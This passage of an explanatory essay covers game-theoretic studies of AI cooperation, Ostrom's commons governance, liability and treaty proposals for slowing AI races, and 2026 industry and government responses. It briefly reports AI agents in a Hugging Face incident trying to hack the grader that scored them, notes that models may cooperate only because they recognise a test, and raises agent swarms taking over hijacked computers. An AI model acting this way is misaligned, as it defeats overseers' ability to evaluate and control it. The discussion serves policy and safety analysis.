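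The payments at zero risk are the best evidence of habit. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, but with no risk the money protects and benefits nobody, so neither caution nor kindness explains the payments. When the researchers asked in separate conversations whether paying or not paying brought more, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they kept paying the same amount. Poor arithmetic could explain some of the waste, because the game did not display the running total, but it can't explain why a player would pay anything in a game without risk.

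Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of six reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. But when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exact fair shares, which left no surplus to cover a shortfall. A model that cooperates well with its own copies may therefore fail when even one partner behaves slightly differently.

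Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Everyone in a group faces the same risk of disaster, so the player that contributes least always has the highest expected earnings. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and one player contributes 18 units instead of 20, which leaves the pool at 118 and the group short of its target. That player expects to keep 2.2 units and the other five expect to keep 2 each, so the player that caused the failure does best, although all six do badly.

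In a population of one group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen, which paid least relative to its partners. At 90 per cent risk, the groups that selection produced reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, the player who paid 18 would also compete with members of successful groups, who kept 20 units each. Selection in that population favoured Gemini, the fair-sharer, at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, it favoured Qwen in both populations. The calculation is not a forecast, because the winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

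This complicates Hendrycks's claim that competition produces selfish AI. A company that kept copying the highest earner within a small team might end up with agents that don't do their share. If it compared agents across many teams, agents that did their share could earn the most, provided that teams lost enough when they failed.

### Differences between developers

The widest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), gives little support to any general link between capability and selfishness. It tested 25 models in 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People playing the game once cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

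A model's maker predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four most capable models each cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and its two cheaper ones about 40 per cent. Google's rate rose with capability, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell as capability grew, from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Companies probably did not intend most of these differences, and training can change such behaviour quickly, as the swings in Avalon-M1's generosity showed.

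A model's average cooperation rate can also obscure why it cooperates. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini behaved as one would expect of a selfish player who values a good reputation only while it is useful. Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have thought about the game ending. Affonso's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

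### Remembering too much

Agents need some memory to reciprocate, but a long memory can also prolong conflict. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Agents with no memory mostly defected in several of the games, and a memory of two rounds usually increased cooperation a great deal. Extending memory further reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 21 per cent when it could see 80.

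When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length, in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so longer text alone had not caused the drop in cooperation. In the real histories, one defection could provoke another, and both stayed on the record for dozens of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players similarly keep retaliating after one of them defects by accident.

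The agents' reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples, from just one game, of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of memory, this training raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But cooperation often declined less when they stopped models from reasoning before each move. Reasoning seems to help when agents think ahead and to do harm when they dwell on past wrongs.

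In ten of the 28 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more however long the memory was. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated consistently in the prisoner's dilemma. All seven models were open and well behind the current leaders, so the problem may already be less common. Still, giving AI agents complete records of one another's conduct, which should help them reward good partners, could also make them slow to forgive.

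### From small games to superintelligence

These experiments are good at testing simple claims about AI agents. For example, Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its cheaper ones, so greater capability does not always make agents less cooperative. Researchers can also isolate a cause by changing a payoff, an instruction or a memory and keeping everything else the same.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what it wants. An agent that empties a lake of fish may be greedy, or it may not have planned beyond the next month. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by estimating a model's preferences and planning errors together. In the study, preferences measured with standard tests from behavioural economics did not consistently predict how models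 acted in three social dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma helped predict behaviour in the others. Watching an agent in a similar situation therefore seems more informative than asking it to make isolated choices about how much it cares for others.

But a ten-round game is not much like the situation of a superintelligence. The agents could not use their points after the game, and most of them, like the students who played for points, had partners of equal power whom they could not eliminate. Fable's behaviour changed sharply between two versions of the same game, so it would be rash to assume that an AI would behave the same way once it could take everything without fear of punishment.

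These studies also cannot rule out rare defections. A model that cooperates in 99.9 per cent of its decisions would look excellent in any of them, but it would probably defect at least once in 1,000 independent decisions. One defection hardly matters in a game about tokens, but it could be fatal if it were irreversible. Even if none of Affonso's roughly 52,000 trials had included a defection, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the defection rate was below about one in 17,000, and only for situations like those in the trials.

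A selfish agent might also cooperate only because it recognised that it was being tested, and models' training data probably includes enough about the prisoner's dilemma for them to recognise it even with the names changed. Cooperation in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence about a very capable system than about a simple one. Defection is harder to dismiss, because an agent gains little by pretending to be selfish, but researchers still have to rule out confusion and habit before attributing it to selfishness.

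## Rules and agreements that change the incentives

Real herders often make rules for shared pastures, unlike the herdsmen in Hardin's example. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals whose users had governed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.

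The fine works by making an extra animal unprofitable for its owner. On the earlier pasture with ten herdsmen, an extra animal left its owner 0.8 better off and the group 1 worse off. If the official catches half of the offenders, a fine of more than 1.6 leaves the owner worse off on average for adding the animal. The official's share of the fines gives him a reason to look for offenders.

Some communities found even easier ways to watch each other. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had fought over the best places to fish. They listed the places, drew lots for them each September and moved to the next place every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A cheat could gain only by taking a good place, and the fisher whose turn it was would be there to object.

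Ostrom also studied commons that collapsed. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which she called design principles. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found broad support for these principles. AI developers meet only some of them.

| Ostrom's principle | How far AI developers meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on the resource itself | Few companies can afford the largest training runs, but nobody knows how much capability is safe |
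| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Developers disagree about what a fair limit would be |
| Users help make the rules | Developers can, but most people at risk cannot |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Much of the work is secret |
| Small penalties first, larger ones for repeated offences | Possible for minor breaches, useless after an irreversible one |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts exist within countries, but there is little between rival states |
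| Governments let users make their own rules | Competition law may forbid it |
| Local rules fit inside larger ones | National and international rules are only beginning |

AI developers' main advantages in coordinating are that they are few and know a great deal about one another's work. But they would impose most of the harm from a failure on other people, and might not get a second attempt. By contrast, villagers who overgraze a shared meadow suffer for it themselves, and can usually change the rule and let the grass recover.

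Competition law can be an obstacle to a coordinated pause, because it is partly meant to stop rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. After Anthropic raised the possibility of such a pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that American antitrust law might prevent it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, identifies the same obstacle. It describes four ways to make developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. A legal requirement largely avoids the antitrust problem because the companies don't have to agree with each other.

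### Making the deployer pay

In Tan's race model, a disaster harms the developer who deploys and the one who holds back equally, so that harm doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Liability makes part of the harm count in the decision, because only the deployer pays damages.

In the earlier example, the investment is 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster costs each developer 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. If the deployer must also pay L after a disaster, deploying a system worth V is better than following only when 0.8V is greater than 10 + 0.2L. Any liability above 350 is therefore enough to deter a developer from deploying a system worth 100. Tan sets the liability at twice the cost of disaster to one developer, or 2,000 here. A developer would then go first only if the system were worth more than 512.5, the value above which the two developers together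 expect a gain.

However, a company can't pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth 300, a judgment of 2,000 deters it no more than one of 300, and it still deploys. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to collect damages.

Tan replies that a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster also discourages it from risking a larger one. This is a fair point, but the deterrent shrinks if most failures would leave no court to award damages. If only one disaster in ten were survivable, the liability needed to stop the system worth 100 would rise from 350 to 3,500. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters, so that the company would pay while it still existed.

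### Sharing the prize

Another way to discourage a rush is to make second place worth more. The table uses the same figures but with no liability, and varies the share of the system's value that goes to the follower.

| Follower's share | Going first beats following if the system is worth more than | Going first brings an expected gain if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 262.5 |
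| 25% | 25 | 350 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 477 |
| About 49% | 512.5 | 512.5 |

When a system's worth lies between the two values in a row, a developer deploys it even though it expects a loss. The two values become equal when the follower's share is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 200/410, or about 49 per cent. A modest share of 25 per cent does little, because a developer would still rush out a system worth only 26. But at 50 per cent nobody would ever want to go first, since the deployer alone pays for the investment. Developers could avoid that problem by sharing the costs as well, in effect running a joint project.

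Tan suggests windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Such a clause would stop a developer from rushing out the system worth 100 only if the developer had to give about 44 per cent of the value to its rival or about 88 per cent to anyone else. Giving the money to the rival takes half as much because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less so.

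The winner might also refuse to pay. If it controlled a superintelligence, its rivals and even its government might be too weak to enforce the contract. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious.

### Inspection and the threat of sabotage

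An agreement to go slowly also needs a way to catch cheats quickly. Suppose a company that secretly breaks the agreement gains 1 unit a month until it is caught, then suffers a penalty of 6 units. It comes out 6 ahead if it hides the breach for a year, but 3 behind if inspectors find it after three months. Faster detection makes cheating unprofitable here, even if the inspectors can't prevent it and the penalty stays the same.

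Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but destabilize its last stage, when each side can see that the other is about to succeed. Prize-sharing could offset this by giving the trailing side a reason to let the other finish.

States that will not accept inspections might try threats, which do not require either side to trust the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival paces gets 5 for racing and 3 for pacing too. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with 0, racing stops being worthwhile once sabotage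 is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed.

But the threat depends on seeing what a rival is doing. This is harder than spotting a missile launch, because a better training method may exist only on a few computers and a state could spread a training run over many sites. A government might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safeguards such as building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

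The threat may also be hard to believe, because a state that bombed a nuclear power's data centre could start a war worse than losing the race. If losing the race would end the state's independence, the threat becomes credible, but a war over a misreading also becomes more plausible. A project that expects sabotage also has reason to hide, protect itself and hurry, all of which an agreement would try to prevent.

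### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the race to build superintelligence with a ban. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and sit on the council that governs the agreement. Neither country could do much alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

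The agreement limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

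To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Monitoring is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. If each H100 runs at half its full speed of about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned size.

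Better methods would undermine that limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years, the unmonitored cluster could do in less than two months what would take it four years today. They therefore also want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers could reveal most violations.

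Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions. If they still pursued superintelligence, the coalition could act to disrupt the project. Sabotage would remain the last resort, but unlike deterrence alone, the agreement would provide inspectors and a shared definition of a violation.

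The agreement would mean giving up benefits from more capable AI, ending the United States' lead and putting researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that continuing the race is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for an agreement did not exist in 2025, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

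Members would have to keep trusting the agreement for decades. If one came to suspect that another was close to success on a secret project, it might withdraw and race, much as a developer in Tan's model deploys first when it expects its rival to deploy. Delay would also make the proposal harder to carry out, because it assumes that governments act before anyone trains AI that can do much of the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues say that once such systems exist, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how people train them, which requires more intrusive inspection. By late 2026, some developers were reporting that AI was already driving much of their progress.

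### What developers and governments did in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted these tools because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

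Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he favored a slowdown, which he thought would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

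He proposed three steps, which need progressively wider agreement:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify them.

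ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what Amodei thought such states might agree on. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison fits only if each side can track how fast the other's AI is improving as well as the Cold War powers could count each other's missiles.

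*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found less agreement elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make its own models safe and already had an incentive to do so because it faced "significant liability". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

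Such endorsements are weak evidence that a company will hold back. In the version of the race where Abraham and colleagues found a stag hunt, a country that has decided to accelerate gets a payoff of 50 if its rival stays at the baseline pace and 30 if its rival also accelerates. It would therefore promise restraint to encourage its rival to hold back, even though it doesn't intend to keep the promise. Admitting evaluators is stronger evidence, because it is much worse for a company that plans to cheat than for one that doesn't.

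Some critics thought the leading companies were protecting themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also looked for a commercial explanation. They may be right about the motive, but a rule that protects established companies can also reduce the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the risk rises as more firms share the same resources. A rule's effect depends on which companies it burdens. A cap on the largest training runs would restrain mainly the leaders, while an expensive licence for every model would mostly keep out small companies.

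Countries outside the leading group have a similar complaint. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies design and present to them. Ostrom's principle that users should help make the rules supports this argument.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report a growing gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Rules that apply only to released models would not address this danger, since a model can do harm inside the company that built it.

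Britain planned to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a global agreement in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, covers people's ability to step in, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Governments may readily accept the principle of human control but struggle to define what would count as breaking it. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human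 control, calls for global action* (2026).

The year's proposals differed a good deal in how firmly they bound anyone.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employees' open letter | A request to the US government |
| A slower pace of development | Endorsed by company heads, with no agreed speed limit |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic committed itself, and OpenAI said it would follow |
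| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for 2027 |

Only the evaluators begin to change anyone's incentives, and a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too. But ABC News reported that President Trump had pushed back against a slowdown, and that the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. Axios reported that about 40 per cent of the stock market's value depended on expectations about AI, so many people outside the race would also lose money in a slowdown.

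### Rules for AI agents

Rules could also restrain the AI systems directly. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems that would do for AI agents some of what identity papers, contracts and courts do for people. An agent would carry an ID that links its actions to a person or company. Others could check the ID before dealing with the agent, report its misconduct and in some cases reverse its actions.

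A reliable ID makes reputation work better, because an agent that cheats can no longer return under a new name. It would also move the penalty to the agent's owner, who can retrain the agent or switch it off, and who will still be there after it is gone.

A platform could also require each agent to post a deposit, which the agent loses if caught cheating. Suppose cheating gains an agent 2 and the platform catches one cheat in four. Any deposit above 8 then makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Every copy of an agent would need its own deposit, so an owner who sent ten copies to betray ten partners at once would risk more than 80. This addresses a weakness of relying on reputation, since the owner could otherwise exploit one good reputation to betray all ten partners before losing it.

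Ostrom's graduated penalties would suit AI agents. A platform could slow an agent down after a minor breach, suspend it after a serious one and ban its owner after several. The platform probably should not leave these penalties to the agents, since the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested preferred rewards to fines.

Agents may also attack the system that judges them. Amodei noted that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. The registry, the deposits and the records would therefore have to run on computers the agents could not reach. People who never deal with the agents would also need a way to complain, since the agents could keep every promise to one another and still harm outsiders.

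An agent could also refuse to register. Banks, websites and companies that rent out computing power could then turn it away. This would be a heavy penalty for an agent that depends on them, but it wouldn't affect one with its own chips and power supply.
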